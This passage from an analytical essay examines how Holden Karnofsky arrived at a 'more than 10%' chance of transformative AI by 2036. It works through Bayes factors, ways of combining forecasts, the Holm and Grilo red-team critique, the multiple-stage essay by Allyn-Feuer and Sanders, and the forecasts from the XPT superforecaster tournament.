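| 0.37 | 1.5 times | Jones | 98.9% |
| 0.67 | 4 times | Davidson | 73% |

With a low elasticity, AI has to do nearly all tasks before growth becomes explosive. Even with Davidson's more generous value, it has to do almost three quarters of them. The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it holds the remaining tasks fixed. Davidson expected AI researchers to find ways to automate or avoid those tasks. Jones doubted they could do this quickly, since science also needs experiments. For example, an AI that needed a bigger particle collider to test its theory would have to wait for someone to build it.

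*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which Open Philanthropy funded, reviewed the arguments on both sides. It found that growth models generally produce accelerating growth if AI can replace human labour, which supports Davidson's main claim. But it listed regulation, physical bottlenecks and the speed of automation among the open questions, and these largely determine whether that condition would hold in practice. In *The limits to explosive growth*, the think tank Foundation for American Innovation considered this review and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. It cited the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the earth has the resources for an economy like today's but thirty times larger. A world economy growing 30% a year would reach that size in thirteen years.

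More detailed models have not removed the disagreement. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, connects investment in computing to automation and then to growth. *On Not Feeling the AGI* notes that it can produce growth of 30% a year. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised its realistic treatment of technology, such as letting better software improve every existing chip while better hardware improves only new ones. Whether such growth is realistic still depends on how much work AI can take over and how soon.

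Bottlenecks mostly affect what happens to the economy after capable AI exists, so they matter less to the 2036 estimate than the length of this debate suggests. They would delay PASTA itself only if they also slowed AI research, or if the tasks AI couldn't do were essential to science.

### Has AI always been just around the corner?

People also commonly dismiss Karnofsky's estimate on the grounds that enthusiasts have been predicting human-level AI for decades and have always been wrong. Karnofsky relied on Muehlhauser's 2016 study of this history for Open Philanthropy. Hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, and people often exaggerate even what the best-known forecasters of that period said. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failure had made them cautious. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems",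 commercial programs for narrow tasks.

On this account, there was one wave of overconfident forecasts about human-level AI, and Karnofsky saw little reason to discount careful estimates made half a century later because of it. But one wave is a small sample, and it included many of the field's founders. Muehlhauser wasn't sure he would have seen through their optimism at the time, though he guessed that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, their most substantial early critic, would have persuaded him. When Karnofsky cited this history and Roodman's report, no outside expert had reviewed either, although Davidson's reviewers had considered much of Roodman's analysis.

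The record of past AI hype counts more heavily against confident predictions than against a ten percent chance. Forecasters who give each of many developments a ten percent chance should expect about nine in ten of them not to happen.

### The odds against any one century

Karnofsky said that his biggest past hesitation about the "most important century" was close to an argument from arithmetic. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is about as long as our past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thought it might, the chance for any given century is below one in ten million, whereas he put the chance for this century at 15 to 30%. The philosopher William MacAskill had made a similar argument in *Are We Living at the Hinge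 of History?*, though with more emphasis on how unlikely any one person is to be among the most influential.

Karnofsky answered that the centuries are not interchangeable. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, people alive today are among the first, and so are unusually well placed to affect everything that follows. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes. He thought it reasonable to expect that humans or their descendants would launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next thousand centuries, a chance of about one in a thousand for each century.

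Raising the probability from one in a thousand to 15% requires evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and raising it to 30% requires evidence more than 400 times as likely. Karnofsky offered some evidence before turning to the details of AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and growth at the present rate can't continue for more than about another 80 centuries. AI research is also less than a century old. These facts make our time unusual, but he didn't calculate how far they raise the probability.

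He also objected to the style of argument, because somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and a rule that would reliably convince those people that they don't is dangerous. But a rule that fails in one century out of a thousand is right in the other 999. His objection works only if that single failure would do more harm than all the false alarms the rule prevents.

The low prior applies to the whole chain of events that Karnofsky described, which ends in a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. Someone who finds that chain implausible can reject its final steps and still accept a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036.

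## How the inputs became "more than ten percent"

Karnofsky never published a formula for turning the inputs into a probability. In the September post, he listed them in a table but didn't say how much weight he gave each.

The table lists two forecasts (the survey of AI researchers and Bio Anchors) and then four arguments about the burden of proof. Of those four, only Davidson's prior includes probabilities of AI arriving.

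| Input | Purpose | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Forecast | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Bio Anchors | Forecast | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Davidson's prior from past effort | Burden of proof | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Economic growth | Burden of proof | None | None | None |
| Past AI hype | Burden of proof | None | None | None |
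| Odds against any one century | Burden of proof | None | None | None |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Conclusion | More than 10% | About 50% | About two in three |

Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, but Karnofsky listed her forecast only as "more than 10%", the same wording he used for his own estimate.

His plainest account of the division is in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen put online, Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky wrote that Bio Anchors, expert surveys, the forecasting site Metaculus and naive extrapolations of economic growth all pointed to a transformation this century. The remaining angles, including Davidson's prior, were mostly there to rebut the idea of a "giant burden of proof". (Growth had changed sides since September, when he had listed it under the burden of proof.)

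On this account, Davidson's 8% is a starting point, not a third forecast to average with the other two. Those two forecasts have to be good enough for a reasonable person to move from 8% to more than ten percent.

### How far the evidence has to move the prior

We can calculate how good that is, although Karnofsky didn't. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

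new odds = old odds × *K*

where *K* is how many times likelier the evidence is if transformative AI is coming by the date than if it isn't. To get from 8% to 10%, *K* has to be (10/90) ÷ (8/92), or about 1.3. A medical test that comes back positive for 65% of people with a disease and 50% of people without it is evidence of that strength, and no doctor would bother to order it.

The later dates need much stronger evidence than 2036 does, although the 2036 claim sounds the most startling of the three. Going from Davidson's 13% to Karnofsky's 50% for 2060 takes a *K* of 6.7, and going from 20% to two in three for 2100 takes 8. Karnofsky had written in August that Davidson's probabilities were lower than his own, "but not much lower". That is fair for 2036 but hard to defend for the other two dates.

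A reader who starts from a lower probability needs a larger *K*. Davidson's figure fell to 4.6% for a reader who could rule out AGI through 2025, and reaching ten percent from there requires a *K* of 2.3.

Nobody knows the *K* of the actual forecasts. Calculating it for the survey would require knowing how much more likely AI researchers are to give answers averaging 20% if the technology really is less than twenty years away than if it isn't, and there is no record of similar surveys to check. The calculation shows how high *K* must be but doesn't prove that the evidence reaches that value, though the value required for 2036 is low.

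### Which forecast he relied on

Karnofsky thought the survey might not be very informative, which leaves Bio Anchors as the remaining input. He wrote that, apart from Davidson's, it was essentially the only method he knew that used objective facts where it could and explicit assumptions where it couldn't. Its dates were therefore based on more than intuition about whether AI was close.

He thought Cotra's dates were probably too late, but he also had an "intuitive preference" for conservative estimates, which he connected to the burden of proof. He didn't say how large either adjustment was, but his best guesses ended up "similar to those of Bio Anchors", so the two must have roughly cancelled out.

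Karnofsky used "conservative" to mean slow to make a claim that most people would find wild. Someone preparing for a danger might instead call it conservative to assume an early date, since that leaves less time to get ready. Karnofsky's caution made his estimate easier to defend to sceptics, but planners shouldn't expect it to include a margin of safety.

The adjustments offset each other more fully at some dates than at others. Karnofsky put the 50% date five years later than in his own summary of Bio Anchors, and his probability for 2100 was about 13 percentage points lower.

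### From mild surprise to fifty percent

In his post on bounding AI timelines, published on 18 November 2021, Karnofsky wrote that he would be at least mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics, he takes mild surprise to mean a probability of 60 to 65%. He lowered the figure to 50% here because he saw a burden of proof that was "significant though not overwhelming".

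He divided the odds by a number between 1.5 and 1.86. He didn't say whether he treated 2036 the same way, but we can apply the same discount to Cotra's figures.

Another way to model his caution is a weighted average of forecasts, which gives Davidson's prior a weight of *w* and Bio Anchors the rest. Karnofsky's figure for 2100 then fixes the weight:

80% × (1 − *w*) + 20% × *w* = 66.7%

Solving for *w* gives about 22%. The table compares both reconstructions with what Karnofsky published. Cotra's 55% for 2060 comes from a straight line between her dates for 50% and 80%.

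| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| Cotra's odds, divided by 1.5 to 1.86 | 11–13% | 40–45% | 68–73% |
| 78% Cotra, 22% Davidson | 16% | 46% | 67% |
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | About 50% | About two in three |

Both methods fall a little short for 2060 and do well for 2100, though the weighted average was bound to do well for 2100. For 2036 they give between 11% and 16%. Karnofsky described a feeling of surprise rather than either calculation, so the calculations don't show how he reached his estimate. But "more than 10%" is about what anyone would get by starting from Bio Anchors and being somewhat cautious. The absence of any acceleration in economic growth also made him more sceptical of early dates such as 2036.

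### A floor under the estimate

For each date, Karnofsky also gave the range of probabilities that he could sympathise with.

| Date | His figure | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 are well inside their ranges, but his 10% for 2036 is the bottom of its range, so it is a lower bound. Reading it as a point estimate would put him at the very edge of what he considered reasonable. A December 2025 comment, evidently his, under Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) called the bounding post probably the best public description of his views at the time and gave his probability for 2036 as 10 to 50%.

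He defended the floor by pointing out that Bio Anchors contains concrete scenarios in which somebody can afford a large enough training run by 2036. Some AI researchers he knew thought even those runs were bigger than necessary. He also suspected that Bio Anchors understated the effect of the investment boom. Profitable AI products could attract more money, which would pay for better algorithms and cheaper computing, and these would make more products profitable.

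The estimate was no higher because many uncertain things would have to go right. If a model can learn important work only by training on very long tasks, there probably won't be enough computing power by 2036. Even with plenty of computing power, fifteen years may be too short to assemble the right training data and environments. A completely new approach might avoid both problems, but he saw no particular reason to expect one by 2036.

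The reasons for the ceiling are persuasive reasons not to be confident. The floor is harder to justify because the sources behind it include lower estimates. Cotra thought any probability from about 2% to about 45% was defensible. Davidson's central estimate was 8%. Half of the surveyed researchers who were asked directly about HLMI within twenty years answered 10% or less. Someone could accept Cotra's whole method, choose her most cautious settings, and still get a number that Karnofsky had little sympathy for.

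A floor is also less informative than a point estimate. A forecaster who believes 12% and one who believes 45% can both say "more than 10%", and only an argument that the probability is 10% or lower would contradict that claim.

Epoch AI encountered this problem when it needed a complete probability curve for Karnofsky in its review of AI timelines. It fitted a gamma curve, as Grace and colleagues had done for their survey, to his figures for 2060 and 2100 and ignored the one for 2036. The curve gives 24% by 2030 and 44% by 2050, and a straight line between those points gives 30% by 2036.

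Epoch AI warned that the gamma curve would miss important aspects of Karnofsky's beliefs, and it does. A gamma curve that reaches 50% in 2060 but only 67% in 2100 has to be extremely spread out, and such a curve climbs fastest at the very beginning. This one reaches 10% in 2024. Karnofsky believed nearly the opposite about the early years, when he thought transformative AI would require several uncertain pieces to fall into place. We can't recover his missing point estimate for 2036 from his estimates for 2060 and 2100.

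### The red-team exercise

In June 2022, Simon Holm and Vasco Grilo examined whether the published sources led to Karnofsky's numbers. They did this for a "red team" challenge, in which participants look for the weak points of an influential argument. Only three of the nine main pieces linked in Karnofsky's table forecast when the technology would arrive. Holm and Grilo read these as putting the chance of arrival by 2036 at 25% for the survey, 18% for Bio Anchors and 8% for Davidson's prior.

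They used each source's figures for 2036 and 2100 to fit lognormal curves, which have a long tail of late dates, and log-uniform curves, which have a fixed earliest and latest date. They then combined the three sources in four ways.

| Method of combining | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of lognormal curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Weighted average of log-uniform curves | 19% | 40% | 74% |
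| Overlap of the log-uniform ranges | 18% | 41% | 80% |
| Lognormal curves pooled like measurements | 8% | 27% | 77% |

Three of the four methods comfortably support "more than 10%", but they all rely heavily on Bio Anchors. The overlap method keeps only the dates that all three sources allow. Those dates are the Bio Anchors range, so the method returns Cotra's forecast unchanged. The two averages give Bio Anchors 65% of the weight, the survey 30% and Davidson's prior 5%.

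Each source's weight is proportional to one divided by its variance, a measure of how spread out its curve is, so narrower curves get more weight. That makes sense when combining several measurements of the same length, where a smaller spread means a better instrument, but in forecasting a narrow curve may only mean that the forecaster is overconfident. Davidson's prior got a weight of 5% because it spreads its probability over many centuries, as anyone who knows as little as Davidson's hermit should.

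The outlier of 8% comes from taking the measurement analogy further. If three independent instruments measure the same length, their combined result is more precise than any of them alone. Combining the three AI forecasts this way produces a curve narrower than any of them, which leaves very little probability for early dates. It gives 8% by 2036 but 77% by 2100, which is higher than the survey's figure. The low figure for 2036 therefore results from a precision about the date that none of the sources supports, rather than from scepticism about AI.

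All four results for 2060 are below Karnofsky's 50%. Holm and Grilo thought this was partly because their curves fit badly between the two dates they had used. Their curve for the survey, for example, gives 41% by 2060, although they had read 49% from the survey's graph.

They concluded that Karnofsky's predictions were reasonable, but asked him to explain how he got from the sources to the figures, preferably by stating the weight of each source in numbers or words, and to describe the influence of anything outside the table. They also wanted a more concrete definition of transformative AI. He had already added a note, suggested in an earlier version of their analysis, that nobody had reviewed the study of past AI hype, but he did not add weights.

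### How much pessimism the figure survives

A simpler test is to average the three estimates with equal weight, without using curves. Karnofsky's 20% for the survey, Cotra's 18% and Davidson's 8% average about 15%. The next table changes one or two of these numbers at a time, using the corrections and alternatives from earlier sections.

| Figures used | Average |
|---|---|
| Survey 20%, Bio Anchors 18%, prior 8% | 15% |
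| Prior without its computing-based rules (5%) | 14% |
| Survey corrected for the five years already past (11%, the lowest possible result) | 12% |
| Survey's median answers under both wordings (5%) | 10% |
| Cotra's conservative figure (2%) | 10% |
| Survey at 5% and prior at 5% | 9% |
| Cotra's aggressive figure (45%) | 24% |

No single pessimistic change brings the estimate below ten percent, though two of them each bring it down to ten percent. Making two changes at once brings it below. A commenter on Holm and Grilo's post saw no reason to depart from Cotra's best guess, and Cotra's 2% is indeed the lowest figure she thought defensible, not a forecast. The survey's 5% is harder to dismiss because it comes from taking the typical researcher's answers at face value and giving the two wordings equal weight.

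Without the survey, the weighted average of Bio Anchors and Davidson's prior falls below 10% only if the prior gets more than 80% of the weight. With the version of the prior that doesn't draw on computing, that threshold drops to about 62%.

We can compare this weight on the prior with one from Epoch AI, which asked eight of its staff to weight five models of AI timelines by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially right. On average, Bio Anchors got 50%, Davidson's prior got 28%, and the other three models shared the rest. Keeping only the first two and rescaling their weights gives about a 14% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

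Individual staff members disagreed widely, with one giving Bio Anchors 83% of the weight and another giving it 14%. Even the second person's weights, rescaled in the same way, lead to 10.5%, because that person gave the prior only 43%. The other three models mostly give later dates, but Epoch AI's combined curve for all five still passes 10% in 2032. The staff chose these weights after the 2021 estimate, and eight people at one research group don't represent the full range of opinion. Still, none of them gave Bio Anchors so little weight relative to the prior that a mix of the two would fall below ten percent.

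Epoch AI found that the method of combining estimates affected the results even more than the weights did. An ordinary average suits models with different assumptions, because each weight can stand for the probability that a model's assumptions are true. For people's overall judgements, Epoch AI instead took a geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying *n* odds together and taking the *n*th root. For 20%, 18% and 8%, this gives 14%, almost the same as the ordinary average. But if we replace Cotra's 18% with her conservative 2%, it gives 7%, while the ordinary average gives 10%. One optimistic source has more influence on the ordinary average, which can't fall below a third of the largest figure when there are three sources, whereas a geometric mean can.

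### Shared assumptions and different milestones

The sources also draw on one another. Davidson's prior borrows from Cotra's work, which began in talks with one of the advisers behind the original ten percent estimate. Holm and Grilo counted six of the nine main pieces in the table as Open Philanthropy's own work. Karnofsky trusted the survey least of the three forecasts, although it is the most independent.

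This affects how much the forecasters' agreement should reassure us, but not the averages, since 20%, 18% and 8% average 15% however they were reached. It also matters for anyone who starts from the prior and updates. Suppose two pieces of evidence each have a *K* of 2. If they are independent, their combined *K* is 4, which raises 8% to 26%. If the second merely repeats the first, the combined *K* is still 2 and the result is 15%. The ten percent claim would survive even complete overlap as long as the first piece was sound, because a *K* of 1.3 is enough. But a mistake shared by all the sources, such as a wrong idea of how much training a transformative system needs, could undermine the whole estimate.

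The three probabilities also refer to different milestones: HLMI for the survey, a tenfold speed-up in economic growth for Cotra, and AGI for Davidson. Karnofsky acknowledged in his footnote that using a single set of probabilities was a simplification. Holm and Grilo mostly agreed with him that the sources should, if anything, underestimate the chance of PASTA, but they wanted to know why he didn't consider this a major issue.

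The difference could be fairly large. The survey's combined curve rises by about 1.1 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2061. If PASTA arrives five years before machines can do every task, the survey's 20% for 2036 becomes about 26%, and the three-way average rises from 15% to 17%. A ten-year gap would add almost four points to the average.

The 15% average can support a lower bound on the probability of PASTA if each milestone in it is at least as hard to reach as PASTA and the forecasts for those milestones aren't too high. It can't serve as a point estimate, because an average across different milestones isn't the probability of any one event.

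## Readers who thought the estimate too high or too thinly supported

A reader can accept this arithmetic and still distrust the result, because most of the reports came from one grantmaker and no established field of experts supported them. Karnofsky expected that reaction and described it in the September post from a sceptic's point of view. The sceptic finds the claim too wild and thinks it resembles the self-delusion of people who want to live at a turning point in history. They don't trust anyone's judgement on such topics, including their own, and worry that the discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular". They will listen once hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

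Karnofsky agreed about the state of the discussion and objected only to waiting. He wasn't sure an academic field would ever form. The reports drew on neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability theory and economic history, and no job or degree makes anyone an expert in all of them. He compared the task to building FiveThirtyEight's election model, which predicts who will win, whereas academic political scientists study how governments and voters interact.

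### Three reasons not to wait

His first reason was that there might not be time to wait for stronger evidence. He feared that transformative AI could resemble a slow COVID-19 pandemic, in which the best available analysis points to something big but institutions have no routine for handling it. He also asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science didn't exist. In that case, he argued, it would be a very bad idea to wait decades for the science before cutting emissions.

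The climate comparison assumes that the danger is real, which the sceptic doubts. It is a good argument about what to do at a given probability, but it does not support a higher probability. And if the chance by 2036 is ten percent, there is a 90 percent chance that a field would have at least fifteen years to develop. Whether to wait then depends on the cost of acting early. Paying a few dozen people to study the problem costs little if AI turns out to be slow, and it helps train the experts the field lacks. The sceptic has a stronger case against expensive or irreversible steps.

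Karnofsky's second reason was Cunningham's Law, the internet adage that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He suggested that experts who could refute the hypothesis might be ignoring it because they found it silly. If so, making it better known would be the best way to hear from them. Some critics came forward, including Holm and Grilo with their red-team exercise, and Open Philanthropy later ran an essay contest on its views about AI.

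The third reason came from his years at GiveWell, which recommends charities based on randomised trials and other solid data. People told him that such a strict standard would exclude some of the best ways of doing good, and he agreed. He concluded that we should ask when our standards of evidence would fail and whether we could accept the failure. In his view, "it's OK to be at some risk of self-delusion and insularity" if that lets us act correctly when it matters most.

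Karnofsky is right that a rule of ignoring every idea without a consensus would block true ideas, since they all start without one, but false ideas start that way too and are far more numerous. As a safeguard, he said people should first investigate as far as they reasonably can, but the sceptic he was answering had complained of being unable to judge the arguments at all. Such a reader can still discount the estimate without dismissing it. Halving it out of distrust, for example, leaves a five percent chance by 2036, which is still high enough to deserve attention.

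### What surviving a review proves

Karnofsky's main evidence that he had looked for flaws was that Open Philanthropy had commissioned outside reviews and the hypothesis had survived them. We can roughly measure the strength of this evidence with the Bayes factor *K*, which is how many times more likely a sound case is to survive review than a fatally flawed one. Suppose a sound case would always survive. Then *K* is 2 if reviewers would miss a fatal flaw half the time, and only 1.25 if they would miss it four times in five. It reaches 10 only if they would catch nine fatal flaws in ten.

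The reviewers could have missed a problem. They worked on separate reports, each within a speciality, and Karnofsky listed no review of the step from the reports to his probabilities. His test was that no report contradicted a clear expert consensus. This was easy to pass, because his overall claims belonged to no field, so there was unlikely to be a consensus for them to contradict. Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was also badly wrong despite being reviewed, but the error made her forecast too late.

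To its credit, Open Philanthropy published the reviews of three of the reports, including serious disagreements from Halpern and Jones. For Carlsmith's report on the brain, which predated that practice, it published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. This openness suggests that it wanted more than endorsements, so the reviews deserve some weight, but they are much weaker evidence than criticism from people who had set out to prove the hypothesis wrong.

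### The people who walk away

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explained in 2023 why such critics might be scarce. He wrote in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments about AGI, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against. He quoted a colleague's comparison with Christian apologetics. Far more people defend Christianity full-time than attack it full-time, so a newcomer will find a ready answer to every common objection, whether or not the religion is true. Similarly, a neuroscientist who finds the case for AI risk absurd will probably work on something else. Such people's parting objections may be easy to rebut, but their case might be much stronger if they spent years developing it.

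The people Karnofsky most needed to hear from had the least reason to reply, which is a serious problem for relying on Cunningham's Law. He could still have been right. The same colleague noted that defenders of evolution had built up a similar stock of answers to creationists, and they were right. But winning most of the arguments is weak evidence when the other side has argued much less.

Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning about loosely defined concepts. His example was the land value tax, which in theory does no economic harm because nobody can produce more or less land. The argument weakens when somebody has to measure what a site would be worth without its buildings. He therefore treated the output of a model like Cotra's as a starting point and added further uncertainty. He thought unknown events, such as wars and pandemics, would mostly delay AGI.

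However, he was arguing against people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at something like 80%. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%, and he gave about a 40% chance that building advanced AI that seeks power would become possible and affordable by 2070. He did not consider AGI soon "particularly likely", but someone who gives it a ten percent chance by 2036 could agree.

In a 2022 forum discussion, just after Google announced its language model PaLM, one commenter strongly rejected the idea that AGI had more than a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, doubting that progress in language would carry over to fields with little data. The same commenter called Karnofsky's estimates reasonable, "if a bit shorter than my own". These statements can both be true, since Karnofsky's deadline was four years later and his milestone was easier to reach. The commenter had also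 never met anyone outside the effective altruism movement, where much of this discussion took place, who seriously expected computers to take over within decades. When others named Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, the commenter conceded that personal acquaintances were a poor sample.

### Ten conditions and a 0.4% chance

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's essay contest, gave a far lower probability than Karnofsky's, even though its date was seven years later. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10% to 45%. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders, who had trained as a semiconductor physicist and won prizes in technology-forecasting tournaments, worked at OpenAI.

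They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of a human, which they made concrete as doing most human work for less than $25 an hour. They then listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
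|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
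| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Much of the gap between this result and Karnofsky's comes from their different milestones. A laboratory would pay more than $25 an hour for an AI that did a leading scientist's work, and it might not need cheap robots. Removing those two conditions raises the result from 0.4% to about 4%, though this correction is rough because the later probabilities assume that the removed conditions hold. Sanders wrote that the odds of AGI by 2043 were "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI. The essay also gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, so its forecast was much closer to Karnofsky's for the century than for the next two decades.

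The price condition lowers the result more than any other, and it depends on how much computation a brain performs. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Cotra on the ideas behind Bio Anchors, understood the essay to assume that reproducing each firing of a synapse takes one to ten million arithmetic operations. Cotra's forecast used a figure of about one. Christiano objected that, on the essay's assumption, GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a brain with a thousand neurons. He acknowledged that the essay allowed for algorithms much more efficient than the brain, but he thought the allowance was too small.

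### The trouble with multiplying

Many readers objected to the method of multiplying ten probabilities, which nearly always gives a small number. Even if every condition had a 79% chance, the result would be only about 10%. Yudkowsky had named this the "multiple-stage fallacy," in which a forecaster lists enough stages to make almost anything look unlikely, forgets that there may be ways around some of them, and doesn't raise the later probabilities enough to reflect success in the earlier stages.

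Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They said that they had kept the conditions general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that they had adjusted each probability for the conditions before it. For example, they gave massive growth in chip production a 46% chance, but said they would have put it much lower if they had considered it alone. They missed at least one adjustment, though. A commenter pointed out that their 30% risk of derailment by war rested largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, even though that estimate assumed the world had already expanded chip production enormously. One of the two called this a great criticism and agreed that the risk might be too high.

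Christiano thought that the conditions could also make up for one another. He compared the method to putting the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average at 1/2⁵, or about 3%, on the assumption that all five must be above average. The correct answer is one half, because a high value for one can offset a low value for another. Likewise, much better algorithms could compensate for expensive chips. He disagreed most about the effect of automating research and development, which he expected to "radically shorten timelines to AGI" through the same feedback loop that is behind PASTA.

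Another commenter kept all ten probabilities but added three events that might put AGI back on schedule: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. If each has a 5% chance, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, which raises the result for 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. A co-author replied that it was very reasonable to include such events. But 5% may be too high. If AGI is decades behind schedule, as the essay implies, a boom is unlikely to make up the whole delay, as the commenter partly conceded.

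One defender of the method thought it premature to call it a fallacy based on two examples. One was the election analyst Nate Silver's six-stage argument that Donald Trump would not win the Republican nomination, which proved wrong. The other was an estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, which nobody can check yet. Businesses use the same method to predict, fairly accurately, how many visitors to a website will buy something. But a business can check each stage against thousands of visitors, while nobody has a record of how often AI projects pass these ten stages.

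Sanders also made an objection that doesn't depend on multiplying. Commenting on another compute-based forecast, Sanders said it failed to connect the date when somebody can train an AGI with the date when AGI transforms the economy. The two could differ because the first AGI may be very expensive. This objection applies directly to Cotra, who defined transformative AI by economic growth, and less to Karnofsky, whose milestone was mainly about what AI can do.

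### What the tournament forecasters expected

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks made forecasts, debated them in teams, and revised them. The main tournament didn't require anyone to give a probability for transformative AI, but some questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the institute, Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into the model and kept Cotra's estimates of how much training a transformative system needs.

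The model has no published 2036 figure for these answers, so the second column below is interpolated linearly between the results for 2030 and 2050. With Cotra's own settings, this method gives 19%, close to her actual figure of 18%.

| Settings | By 2030 | By 2036, roughly | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 3% | 7% | 31% |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 8% | 20% | 60% |
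| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 14% | 32% | 71% |
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 19% | 46% | 78% |

The superforecasters' median answers therefore put the estimate slightly below ten percent. They expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every 1.6 years, a faster rate than Cotra assumed, although their question covered only image recognition. Their spending forecasts lowered the estimate by more than this raised it. They predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their later forecasts imply that the cost would double only every 8.4 years. At that rate it would reach about $94 million in 2036, compared with $45 billion under Cotra's settings.

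Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million to train, already more than the record cost the superforecasters had predicted that year for 2024. Hadshar reports that many of them had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, although by one analysis the cost had been doubling about every six months. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. Others replied that the forecasters had finished before ChatGPT appeared and before anyone had published much about GPT-4. But Cotra had made her forecast two years before theirs, and she came fairly close on spending.

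The tournament also included direct questions about advanced AI. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, and about 20% by 2050. A straight line between these two figures gives about 7% by 2036. The same calculation gives about 20% for the AI experts, but only five of them answered. Another question described a system that could pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and do well on two other tests. The superforecasters' median date for such a system was 2060, and they gave a 5% chance that it would exist before 2035.

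The superforecasters' median answers, whether direct or fed into Cotra's model, thus put the chance by the mid-2030s at about 5 to 8%, a little below ten percent. They gave much lower figures in a survey after the tournament. They put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.8%, defining it as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They gave such growth only a 3% chance by 2100, which is inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. They put AGI by 2070 at 13%, while a straight line through their answers about Bostrom gives about 42%. The survey's stricter definition may explain part of that gap, since it required AGI to be cheap enough to replace human labour or to transform the world just as profoundly. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and no team discussion, so the tournament answers probably better reflect what the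 superforecasters believed.

Other skilled forecasters expected AGI much sooner. Hadshar cites a January 2023 forecast by Samotsvety, Sempere's own group, of a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. A reader who wants to defer to good forecasters has to choose among them, and that choice matters more than any of the adjustments above.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared those answers with the predictions. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. On three other tests of AI progress, the experts also gave the actual outcome at least twice the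 probability that the superforecasters did. Both groups expected far more progress than occurred in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

These results are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figures for AI, but they aren't enough to work out how far to raise those figures, because a system that can win a mathematics medal may still be unable to run a laboratory. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Scott Alexander was harsher on Cotra's critics in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, where he concluded that events had proved her contemporaries wrong in most cases where they challenged her assumptions. In 2030 the tournament's next large set of questions comes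 due, including the one about Bostrom and AGI, to which superforecasters gave 1% and AI experts 9%.

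## Readers who thought the estimate too low

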